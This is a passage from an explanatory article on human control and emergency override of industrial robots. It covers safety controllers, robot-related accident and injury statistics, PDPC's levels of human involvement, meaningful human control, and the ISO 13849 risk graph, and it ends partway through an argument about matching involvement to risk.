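# Human control and emergency override of safety-critical industrial robots

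## Industrial robots, their controls and the people near them

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a factory. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), defines it by its "variable programmed motions". The same arm can weld door frames and later be reprogrammed to stack boxes. An override is any way for a person to stop the robot, take control of it or change its action against its current commands, such as the familiar red emergency-stop button.

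For decades after the first robots entered car plants in the early 1960s, human control over them was fairly simple. The arm repeated a fixed program inside a fence, and anyone going in was supposed to switch it off first. Software now chooses some robots' movements, and sometimes their tasks. Frameworks for governing AI propose matching the degree of human control to the risk a machine poses. How well this works in a factory depends on the hardware there and where people are in relation to it.

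The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, estimates that 5 million robots were in use in factories at the end of 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the figure seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. Nobody keeps a worldwide register of robots.

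### From the task program to the motors

The current chapter of the US manual, OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, lists four basic components: the manipulator (the arm), the control system, the teach pendant and the end-effector, which is the gripper, welding gun or other tool at the arm's tip. A working installation, or cell, contains much more. One example is a cell in which an arm lifts hot castings out of a die-casting machine.

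The task program lists the robot's steps, with their positions, speeds and conditions. The robot waits until the die has opened, moves to the point above the casting, closes the gripper and withdraws. The robot controller, a computer in a cabinet beside the cell, reads the program, works out a path between the positions and, many times a second, converts that path into a target angle for each joint. Power electronics called drives turn the targets into current for the motors. Sensors on the joints measure their actual angles, and the controller corrects any difference from the targets. A plant network links the controller to the casting machine, to the computers that schedule production and often to the robot maker's remote service.

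Technicians write and adjust the program with the teach pendant, a hand-held screen with keys. They steer the arm slowly to each point and store that position. This work can put them inside the fence with a powered arm, so the pendant has an emergency-stop button and an enabling device, a switch that the technician must hold for the arm to move.

A second system, the safety controller, protects people near the robot. It consists of the hardware and software that carry out safety functions, and it may sit in its own box or on separate circuits inside the robot's cabinet. It takes inputs from the gate switch, light curtains (rows of beams across an opening), laser scanners that sweep the floor and emergency-stop buttons, and its output acts on the drives. If a worker opens the gate while the arm is moving, the safety controller stops the arm, and the task program should not be able to override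 the stop. Engineers keep the two controllers separate because the robot controller runs large software that changes with every new job, while the safety controller runs a small program that rarely changes and can be tested thoroughly. The separation also matters when an attacker gets into the plant network.

### Fenced arms, shared space, wheels and legs

The fenced arm is the classic type. It is fast and often heavy, and the fence protects people by keeping them away from it.

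A collaborative arm shares its workspace with people. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, describes four methods of protecting them. In monitored standstill, the arm stops when a person enters the space, and its power stays on while the control system checks that it does not move. In hand guiding, the person guides the arm with a button or joystick, and it stops when they let go. Speed and separation monitoring lets the person and the arm move at the same time. Sensors measure the distance between them, and the arm stops if that distance falls below a minimum that depends on both speeds, the reaction time of the brakes and control system, and the sensors' measurement error. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits the force and pressure of a collision to levels set for the human body.

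"Collaborative" describes the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, which can be dangerous even when the arm alone is not. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* recounts collision tests by the German Aerospace Center with a lightweight arm, some of them with a screwdriver, a knife or a needle as the tool. With collision detection off, tools went deep into soft tissue. EU-OSHA, drawing on IFR, reports that a large share of collaborative arms work next to people on separate or successive tasks rather than collaborating with them. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 10% of respondents in industry reported using collaborative robots at their workplace.

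Mobile robots carry loads around a building, and some also carry an arm. The danger zone moves with the robot, so a fence is rarely practical, and the people in its path may have nothing to do with its work. IFR (2026) classes these machines as professional service robots and does not include them in the five million industrial robots. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

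Humanoids, with two arms and usually two legs, are still rare in factories. The Bulgarian outlet Таралеж cites an IFR figure of about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use (*Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, 2026). Some buyers wanted data for training AI models, and carmakers testing them typically use fewer than ten. A legged robot also has to balance, which complicates switching it off.

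Any of these robots can run on a fixed program or on a learned model, which is software trained on data to turn camera images, and perhaps a spoken instruction, into the next movement. IFR, as reported by The Robot Report, describes a shift from rule-based automation to robots that learn new tasks autonomously. An engineer can check a fixed program by reading its list of points and running the arm through them slowly to see every place it will go. A learned model has no such list, so a part lying at a new angle or a change in the light may produce a path that nobody has watched before. This also makes the arm less predictable for the people nearby. For arms that may touch people, EU-OSHA advises that all movements should be "logical and predictable for the operator".

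The motors, drives and safety controller can stay the same. If the safety controller enforces a cap on speed, force or reach, the cap holds no matter which software chose the movement. Instead of checking a path, the engineer therefore has to set limits within which any path is acceptable, which is harder when the work needs speed or force. Robots of this kind also have their own cameras, wireless links and update channels, and PYMNTS observes that attackers could get in through any of them.

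### Hazard, harm, risk and safeguard

Safety engineers give a few everyday words narrow meanings. Harm is injury or damage to health. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a swinging arm, a sharp gripper or pressurized air in a hose. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A fast arm is the same hazard behind a locked fence as on an open floor, but the risk is much lower behind the fence.

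A safeguard is a barrier or protective device that keeps people from a hazard the designer could not remove. Fences and light curtains are both safeguards, but a fence physically blocks people, while a light curtain protects someone only if the beam, wiring, safety controller, drives and brakes all respond when the person steps through. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly when needed, and a safety function is a function whose failure could immediately increase the risk of injury. Monitored standstill is an example because the power stays on, so the worker's hands are safe only as long as the control system keeps the arm still.

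Some of the risks EU-OSHA lists come from how much workers trust a robot, not from the machine itself. Workers who trust it too little, often after false alarms, become anxious and distracted. Those who trust it too much stop watching it, which is a problem for any safety system that relies on a person to step in.

### Who answers for what

The manufacturer makes the arm and its controller, usually without knowing what the arm will be used for. The integrator is the firm that combines the robot, its tool and its safeguards into a working cell, so it is the first party able to judge the risk of the finished cell. The employer trains people, maintains the equipment and keeps the safeguards in place under production pressure. Operators and maintenance workers follow the procedures and are the most likely to need the override. The regulator writes or enforces the rules, inspects workplaces and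 investigates accidents.

The main international standard, ISO 10218, follows the same division. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that Part 1 covers the design and manufacture of the robot, and Part 2 covers the integration of robots into applications and cells. The 2025 revision incorporated the rules for collaborative applications, previously in a separate document, and added safety-related cybersecurity requirements.

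A standard of this kind is a technical document that experts agree on through a standards body. It is not binding by itself, unlike a law, which carries penalties. In Europe, harmonised standards link the two. The law (currently the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation will replace) sets broad requirements, and a product is presumed to meet them if its manufacturer follows a harmonised standard. Manufacturers may prove compliance another way, but few choose to. In the United States the link is looser. On a 2012 copy of its robotics page, OSHA says the consensus standards listed there "are NOT OSHA regulations", though they offer guidance. OSHA describes even the robot chapter in its own manual as technical information for its inspectors.

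Voluntary frameworks have even less force. For example, an organisation faces no penalty for ignoring the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, unless a customer writes it into a contract. Much of the advice on matching human control to risk comes from voluntary frameworks.

### How robots injure people

On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan was giving trouble, and Robert Williams, aged 25, went to fetch parts by hand. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a secondary account, says he had climbed to the third level of the storage rack when the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, still active, crushed him from behind. The plant had a tagging procedure for people who went in among the robots, but nobody had taught it to him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States,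 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes this as the first robot-related death in the United States. A stop button would not have helped because no one was there to press it. The robot kept working, and half an hour passed before anyone found him.

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, was killed in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. Unhooking the safety fence around the robot would have cut its power, but he climbed over the fence instead. According to Hackaday, he then accidentally set the arm moving in manual mode, and it crushed him while his colleagues looked on. They did not know that opening the fence would have stopped the machine.

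Later deaths followed a similar pattern. Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes a worker who entered a die-casting cell in 1984 without shutting off the power, another who was on top of a robot looking for his tools when the moulding machine cycled, and a third who was clearing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again. He counted 41 robot-related deaths in the US from 1992 to 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them, and in 32 the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact. At least 24 people died during maintenance, mostly while clearing jams, cleaning sensors or finding faults in the cases where the type of maintenance was recorded. The typical victim had therefore approached the machine because something had gone wrong with it, and may have been out of reach of any stop button.

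Nonfatal injuries are far more common. Employers must report any work-related amputation, hospital admission or loss of an eye to OSHA within 24 hours. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in those reports for 2015 to 2022. In the 54 accidents with stationary robots, people mainly lost fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. In the 23 with mobile robots, they mainly broke bones in the legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

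The newest and largest set of cases comes from insurance records. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. About a fifth were strains from lifting, pushing or similar effort, which no override would have prevented. One worker reached under an automated vehicle for its safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and the researchers think better safety standards may have helped. However, they lacked the reliable employee numbers needed to calculate a rate, and the data end in 2020, when the pandemic idled many plants. They label 76% of the claims "collaborative", but that category covers any shared application, including welding and material handling, so the figure is weak evidence about force-limited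 arms, which hardly existed in 2001.

All of these counts are too low. The US census of fatal injuries had no code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and believes he missed cases. EHS Today reports an earlier NIOSH figure of at least 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. Layne's count may be lower because he discarded records that mentioned a robot but did not confirm that one was involved. The severe-injury reports cover only employers under federal OSHA, which excludes states with their own programmes, such as Michigan, which ties with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count. The Ohio claims omit the self-employed, most very large employers, which insure themselves, and workers who never filed a claim because they feared retaliation.

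The gaps are wider on human control. These figures leave out near misses, so they can't be used to tell how often an override prevented an injury. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues coded whether anyone tried to stop the robot, or whether software had chosen its movement. Most of the machines in Layne's cases were traditional industrial robots, and the most recent accident in any of these counts happened in 2022.

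## Levels of human involvement

An investigator would need categories to record how much control people had over a robot before an accident. AI governance commonly uses three levels of human involvement, which describe how much of a machine's deciding and acting depends on a person. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) defines these levels clearly enough to test. It is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) for organisations that use AI at scale.

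### In, over and out of the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the person keeps full control and the AI only supplies recommendations or other input. Decisions "cannot be exercised without affirmative actions by the human", so a robot at this level does not move until someone approves the action. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition but makes the final decision. The AI has to give the doctor enough information for an informed choice, such as the factors it used and their weights.

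In a human-over-the-loop arrangement, which PDPC also calls human-on-the-loop, the person is "in a monitoring or supervisory role" and can take over if the model fails or something else unexpected or undesirable happens. The person can also adjust parameters while the system runs. A robot at this level works by itself while an operator supervises it.

In a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, nobody oversees the execution of decisions, and the AI has full control "without the option of human override". PDPC's examples are a shop's product recommendations and an airline system in which software optimises the schedule using another model's forecasts of demand or disruptions. PDPC also offers a matrix of the probability and severity of harm to help organisations choose a level of human involvement.

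These definitions suit a single decision that can wait, such as a diagnosis. A robot controller sends new targets to the joints many times a second, too often for a person to approve each one. A person can only approve something larger, such as one pick, one job or a whole shift's work. Two factories could therefore both claim to have a human in the loop, even if a worker in one approves every pick and a worker in the other presses "start" each morning.

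PDPC's example of human-over-the-loop is a GPS navigator that offers several routes. The driver picks one and can change the settings on the way. But the driver is also driving, so the software only makes recommendations, which also fits PDPC's description of human-in-the-loop. One product can also have two levels. Suade Labs, which sells software that helps financial institutions with regulation, chose human-in-the-loop for the software's results because interpreting them takes expertise and mistakes are costly. It chose human-over-the-loop for tuning the model.

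### Ten levels and four stages

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes a much finer scale, with ten levels of automation. It reviews how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. Later writers usually quote the ten levels in a condensed form. The right-hand column below gives the nearest of PDPC's levels.

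| Level | What the computer does | Nearest PDPC level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help: the person decides and acts | None (manual work) |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Over the loop |
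| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Over the loop, if the person can still step in |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Over the loop, if the person can still step in |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Over or out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a robot because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. If the worker is away, a level 5 arm stays still, while a level 6 arm moves. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out. The scale does not specify whether that person can still stop the arm, and without a working override they can only observe, however complete the reports are.

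A single scale also suggests that the technology is heading towards level 10, which *Foundation for a classification of collaboration levels for human-robot cooperation in manufacturing* (2019) argues is wrong for shared work. Automation aims to remove the person from the task, while collaboration gives the person and the robot the parts that each does well, so more automation is not necessarily progress. The paper proposes parallel levels for the person and the robot instead of a single scale. It also notes that "autonomy" has nearly opposite meanings in different fields. In industrial automation, high autonomy implies that the operator can specify the robot's behaviour, whereas in cognitive science a machine is autonomous if an operator cannot fully control it.

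In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set the degree of automation separately for each stage, from low to high. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace them.

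Suppose a robot arm has to lift castings out of a bin one at a time. In one version of the cell, a worker looks into the bin and taps the position of a casting on a screen, and the arm fetches it. In another, cameras scan the bin, a learned model finds the castings and chooses one, and the worker sees a green outline with a "confirm" button. Neither arm moves until the worker presses something, so both cells are human-in-the-loop.

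The two cells have little in common when graded by stage. The worker who taps gathers and analyses the information and makes the decision, and only the action is automatic. The worker who confirms has a small part in the decision and none in the other stages. If a colleague reaches into the bin from the far side, the worker who taps may well see the hand because they are already looking there. The worker who confirms will see it only if it is in the camera's view and they look beyond the green outline.

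The stages describe how a designer has divided the work, not how people behave while doing it. Kaber argued that these models, which are based on human information processing, may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so their predictions don't match real-life observations. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with much of this critique. A four-stage profile of the bin cell still helps show what the worker can see and change, but it is weak evidence of what the worker will do at the end of a shift.

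### Four powers in one phrase

The term "human control" covers at least four different powers over a robot: approving an action beforehand, supervising it, stopping it, and setting the limits within which the robot acts. These powers are used at different times and often belong to different people.

Approval comes before the robot moves, so it can prevent a bad action altogether, but only if the problem shows in what the person reviews. It does not protect someone who walks into the arm's path a second after the approval.

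Supervising a robot while it works achieves nothing unless the supervisor can act on what they see. In 1981, Kenji Urada's colleagues watched a robot arm crush him and did not know how to stop it. PDPC's definition of human-over-the-loop sensibly requires the supervisor to be able to take over.

Stopping a robot requires little knowledge of its job. Someone who knows nothing about die casting can press the emergency stop button on a die-casting robot. But the button doesn't let them choose a better action, and people usually press it when something has already gone wrong.

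An integrator may set limits on a robot, such as a cap on speed or reach, months before production starts, and these apply even to movements that nobody approved or watched. The historian David Mindell even calls full autonomy a myth, because a robot always acts within constraints that its designer imposed. *Foundation for a classification of collaboration levels for human-robot cooperation in manufacturing* explains that, on this view, anyone working with a robot is also cooperating with its programmer. This is true, but it doesn't show that the worker is safe, because the designer may have set the limits badly or never considered the situation the worker is now in.

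PDPC's three levels cover approval, supervision and override, but not limits on what the robot can do. A slow arm alone behind a locked fence and a fast mobile robot in a busy corridor could both be classed as human-out-of-the-loop, although the people nearby face very different risks. The omission is most serious for robots that run on learned models, because they rely on limits instead of a check of each path.

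### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control came from the debate over autonomous weapons. People feared a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible. They argued that humans, not computers, should ultimately stay in control, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that a system must satisfy.

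The tracking condition requires the system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. In a factory, one such reason is that the arm must not hit anyone, and one such fact is that a person has stepped into its path. If the arm slows down or stops for that person, it is tracking both. An arm that can't detect people fails the condition, even if it never leaves its programmed path.

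The tracing condition requires that the outcome of the system's operations always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and why others might fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

Both conditions come from a theory of free will. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* builds on "guidance control", the idea that people control an action when it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. On this account, the person need not be steering at the time, so an integrator can have meaningful control over a robot that runs at night if the robot responds to the right things and the integrator understood what they were building.

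The death of Robert Williams at the Ford plant in 1979 shows that one condition can be met when the other is not. The machine did not respond to a person's presence in the storage rack, so tracking failed. Tracing looks easier to satisfy, because an investigator could have asked who should have taught Williams the plant's safety procedure.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven call their conditions necessary, so a system could meet both and still not be under meaningful control. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons should take priority when they conflict. An employer may want the arm to restart quickly after a jam, while the maintenance worker inside the fence wants it to stay off. The condition refers to the reasons of designers and deployers, so the worker's safety depends on whether they count it among their own reasons.

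### Counting the questions a machine asks

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to make the labels exact using computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can work out in principle. They model the machine as an oracle machine, an idealised computer that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. If T is the machine and f is the function that turns its questions into the person's answers, the two together compute a function written T^f.

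A machine's question to a person is a "real query" if the computation branches on the answer and at least two branches have different sets of possible outputs. A machine that asks for an opinion and ignores it has not made a real query. The person may also answer with an emergency-stop symbol, which halts the machine with no output, but this option alone doesn't make a query real.

The number of real queries gives three kinds of set-up:

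- **Trivial monitoring** has none. The machine computes a total function, meaning one with a fixed output for every input, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In computability theory this is a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction** has more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This is a Turing reduction, in which the machine and the person hand the work back and forth.

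In the bin-picking cell, the worker who can only accept or reject the outlined casting is doing trivial monitoring. Choosing one of three possible grasps on the screen for the arm to carry out would be an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the worker would choose a casting, the software would propose an approach, the worker would move part of the path, and the software would plan again.

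This classification groups systems differently from PDPC's. The worker with the "confirm" button is human-in-the-loop under PDPC's definition, because nothing happens without approval, but Chiodo and colleagues put a yes-or-no choice about a single proposal in the lowest of their three classes. They equate trivial monitoring with human-on-the-loop where the supervisor can only stop the process. In this cell, a supervisor who can also change parameters, as PDPC's definition of human-over-the-loop allows, would have more influence than the worker who approves every pick, so human-in-the-loop does not always mean more control than human-over-the-loop.

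The mathematics is a poorer guide to what people can do. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2^20 (more than a million) options, although almost anyone can answer twenty questions and nobody could read the whole list. Chiodo and colleagues use this example and accept that people don't behave like abstract oracles.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety. Each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones, and the person has more chances to correct the machine. This is plausible for setting up a robot's job, when there is time to think, but much less convincing for a moving arm. In the model, the human oracle answers instantly, while a real arm covers some distance before the worker has read the question. Chiodo and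 colleagues also warn that long interactions can tire people and that many small exchanges may hide how little the person changes.

"Trivial" is also a misleading word for the power to stop a robot. A halted credit-scoring program produces no score, but the position in which a robot arm halts matters a great deal, because it may have a hot casting in its gripper or a person underneath. The paper calls stopping a "crucial safety role", but its mathematics treats every stop as the same blank output.

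### Who gets the blame

With trivial monitoring or an endpoint action, the person's contribution is fairly easy to work out, because they decided whether to use the machine and whether to accept its output. With involved interaction, the person may give dozens of answers, and even a full record may not show which one led to the accident. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off, since the set-ups that explain most about the machine's reasoning make it hardest to assign responsibility. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't test it on accident data. An engineer might sometimes be able to identify the answer that led to the accident by replaying the job with one answer changed, although the replay can't show how the worker would have answered the questions that followed.

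When responsibility is easy to assign, it can also be assigned unfairly. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel was supposed to take over if anything went wrong, a role Chiodo and colleagues class as trivial monitoring. The employee was looking down, but the software gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. By their account, the employee bore the criminal and civil liability and the company did not, despite allegations of flawed technology and a poor safety culture. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects the machine by absorbing the blame.

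One proposal for involved interactions is that courts look to British asbestos cases. Workers had developed mesothelioma after exposure at several firms, and nobody could prove which firm's fibres had caused it. The House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. The manufacturer, integrator and employer might share liability similarly after a robot accident, though measuring each one's contribution would be harder than counting years of exposure.

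### Four hard cases

When a distracted worker walks through a light curtain, the safety controller stops the robot arm. The worker triggers the stop without deciding to, and may not even notice, so it is a protective stop rather than an emergency stop or other override. Under PDPC's definitions, the stopping function is human-out-of-the-loop because nobody approves or supervises the stop, and the worker should not be able to cancel it. It is still one of the best safeguards in the cell, and requiring a person to approve each stop would make it worse.

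Meaningful human control accounts for this case better. The arm responds to a relevant fact, and an investigator can trace the response to the integrator who chose where to put the beams. The tracking is narrow, though, because a light curtain reacts to a pallet in the same way as to a person and can't detect someone who is already past it.

**A worker approves a plan but can't see the movement.** Someone in a control room reads "move 200 castings to the press" and approves it. The plan is human-in-the-loop, at level 5 on the ten-level scale. The 200 movements that follow are human-out-of-the-loop unless someone else is watching and can step in. If a learned model chooses each path after the approval, the worker has not approved any path. PDPC's requirement for enough information would rule out the worst versions of this arrangement, but it's unclear from its definition whether a description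 of the task is enough or whether the worker has to see the cell. Tracing is also doubtful. The worker named in the record had no way of knowing what the arm would do, and could easily become another moral crumple zone.

When one supervisor monitors forty mobile robots and can take over any of them, the arrangement is human-over-the-loop on paper. But if the supervisor looks at each robot for ten seconds in turn, each one goes unwatched for six and a half minutes between looks, long enough to travel almost 400 metres at one metre per second. In practice, the supervisor has to rely on the robots to raise alarms, and they won't do so for problems they fail to detect. This reliance puts the arrangement close to level 9, where the computer decides whether to inform anyone.

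Supervisory jobs like this are not new. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation over the previous 15 years had created posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in such posts may not stay alert, but even a perfectly alert supervisor could not watch forty robots at once. It would be more accurate to give a level of involvement for each robot at each moment. The supervisor is over the loop for the robot on the screen, and out of the loop for the others unless their alarms work. The definition also leaves out people walking near the robots, though they may be the only ones close enough to press a stop button in time.

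PDPC's definitions don't clearly cover a robot whose only override is a button that nobody stands near. The robot isn't strictly human-out-of-the-loop, because an override exists, and it isn't human-over-the-loop, because nobody is supervising. The oracle-machine model doesn't help either, because it doesn't represent how far the person is from the button. For safety purposes, the robot should count as human-out-of-the-loop whenever nobody could notice a problem, reach the button and press it before the harm occurs. The level then depends on the floor plan and the shift rota as well as on the machine. For example, the same robot could be human-over-the-loop at noon and human-out-of-the-loop at midnight, when the only technician on duty is at the other end of the building.

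## Setting the level of involvement by risk

An employer has to choose one of the three levels of involvement for each robot. Singapore's matrix helps an organisation choose how far a person should be involved in a decision. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, gives the reliability that a safety function needs. The two methods are easy to confuse because both depend on how severe the harm would be, but the employer has to decide separately whether someone should watch the robot and how reliable its stop circuit must be.

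### Singapore's matrix

The two-by-two matrix in PDPC's 2020 framework plots the probability of harm against its severity, where harm means harm to an individual or organisation from a decision about them. This wording suits a loan application better than a robot arm, which can injure a passer-by without anyone making a decision about that person. What counts as harm also varies by sector, from a wrong diagnosis in a hospital to a poor recommendation in a clothes shop.

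PDPC gives one worked example, an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides what to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop whether bad recommendations are common or rare. PDPC doesn't assign a level of involvement to the cells for severe harm, but the natural extension is human-over-the-loop if the harm is unlikely and human-in-the-loop if it is likely.

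In a footnote, PDPC lists other factors that an organisation may consider: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible and the person affected can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful at all. PDPC calls a human in the loop unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. Since a driverless vehicle can kill, PDPC in effect accepts that a high-severity system may act without human approval.

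Grab, a ride-hailing company, used feasibility in this way. Its software makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, so reviewing each for only one second would take more than 80 people at any moment. Grab also judged that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life, and it chose human-out-of-the-loop. The choice was easy because both considerations supported it. A robot's movements can be too fast to review but also dangerous, and the matrix has no rule for when feasibility and risk conflict.

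Paragraph 3.18 of the framework covers safety-critical systems. PDPC considers it prudent that "a person be allowed to assume control" of them, with enough information from the AI system to make meaningful decisions. Where human control is not possible, the organisation should ensure that the system can shut down safely. This advice applies wherever the system falls in the matrix, so a low probability of harm does not justify leaving a dangerous robot with neither an override nor a safe shutdown.

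The advice is weak, however. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide written with Singapore's regulators, only advises organisations to consider whether it is "necessary and feasible" to have controls that shut a system down gracefully or return it to a safe state after a failure. Neither document explains what a safe state would be for a machine holding a heavy load.

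### How machinery engineers assess risk

Machinery engineers have their own procedure, taken from the standard ISO 12100. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes it step by step.

The designer first defines the limits of the machine, which include the space it needs, how long it will last and how people will use it, including foreseeable misuse such as defeating a safeguard. The designer then looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including setup, programming, automatic running, fault clearing, cleaning and maintenance. For each hazard the designer estimates the risk and decides whether to reduce it.

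In this estimate, the probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether someone could avoid or limit the harm. At this stage the designer assumes that the machine has no protective measures, so the estimate doesn't include the effect of a fence before anyone has worked out what the fence must achieve. The designer also assesses each task separately, such as stacking boxes and clearing a jam, even if the same arm could cause the injury in both.

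ISO 12100 also sets an order for reducing risk. The designer should first try to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the machine, for example with a lighter arm or a rounded tool. Safeguards come next, and information for users comes last, which would include an instruction to watch the robot carefully. DGUV also puts organisational measures in this last group and accepts relying on this group only in exceptional cases, where technical protection would not be economically reasonable.

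The emergency stop is a "complementary" measure. It should work when the guards and protective devices have failed or someone has defeated them, and it must never weaken them. DGUV concludes that ISO 13849 also applies to the emergency stop, because people expect it to work in those circumstances. Machinery engineers thus treat a human override as a backup, however high the risk.

### The risk graph

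If a safeguard depends on part of the control system, the designer has to decide how reliable that part must be. The designer makes three choices on the risk graph to find the required performance level, from a to e, with e the most reliable.

- **Severity** is S1 for a slight injury that normally heals and S2 for an irreversible injury or death.
- **Exposure** is F2 if people enter or reach into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or if they spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. Otherwise it is F1. In an eight-hour shift, a twentieth is 24 minutes, and it makes no difference whether one person or several people spend them there.
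- **Avoidance** is P1 if a person could avoid the harm under specific conditions and P2 if they scarcely could.

These choices produce eight branches. The grades below are those in DGUV's guide, and the illustrations are hypothetical.

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | P1 | a | A slow gripper could pinch a finger during a weekly check |
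| S1 | F1 | P2 | b | The gripper closes too fast for the worker to pull away |
| S1 | F2 | P1 | b | A worker loads the slow gripper every minute |
| S1 | F2 | P2 | c | A worker loads the fast gripper every minute |
| S2 | F1 | P1 | c | A worker enters once a day near a heavy, slow arm, with room to step back |
| S2 | F1 | P2 | d | A worker enters once a day near a heavy, fast arm |
| S2 | F2 | P1 | d | A worker stands near the heavy, slow arm all shift, with room to step back |
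| S2 | F2 | P2 | e | A worker stands near the heavy, fast arm all shift |

The results match the sum 2s + f + p, where s (severity), f (exposure) and p (avoidance) are each 1 for the worse choice and 0 for the better one. The sum runs from 0 for level a to 4 for level e. Severity therefore counts as much as exposure and avoidance together, and a hazard that could kill needs at least level c at this stage.

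When judging whether a person could avoid the hazard, the designer must not assume that the control system is working. DGUV gives the example of rollers that normally push the operator's hand away, but could draw it in if a control fault reversed them. For the same reason, an arm that is slow only because its software limits the speed doesn't qualify for P1. The designer may count measures that don't depend on the function under assessment, such as a fixed fence.

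The 2023 edition of the standard reduces the guesswork in choosing between P1 and P2. Designers rate five factors A, B or C, and the combined ratings determine the choice, according to IBF Solutions, a safety software firm. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists three factors that can each justify P2 alone: the hazard arises too quickly, the person has no room to move away, or the person can't perceive the danger. Unskilled users and complicated operation justify P2 only in combination with other unfavourable factors. A learned model could plausibly worsen the perception rating, because people nearby may not recognise a movement as dangerous until it is well under way.

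Under the standard, the designer also starts by assuming that the hazardous event is likely. A designer who can show that its probability is low may reduce the required level by one grade, though never below level a, and must justify and document the decision. The suggested evidence in the 2015 edition was reliability data and the accident history of comparable machines. A robot with a newly trained model has little of either, so its designer would struggle to claim the reduction.

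The risk graph is an aid, and if a product standard specifies a level, that level takes precedence. For robots, this means checking ISO 10218 first. Neither method covers attackers, who could make harm far more likely. PDPC excludes catastrophic failure caused by cyberattacks, and ISO 13849-1 refers designers to other documents on IT security.

The matrix and the risk graph account for human ability in opposite ways. Under the natural extension of the matrix, a greater chance of severe harm means giving a person more to do. On the risk graph, a person's inability to get out of the way raises the reliability required of the machine's own safety function.

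### The argument for more involvement at higher risk

The idea behind using the matrix this way is a short argument:

1. Human involvement reduces risk.
2. Greater risk warrants greater reduction.
3. Therefore, greater risk warrants more human involvement.

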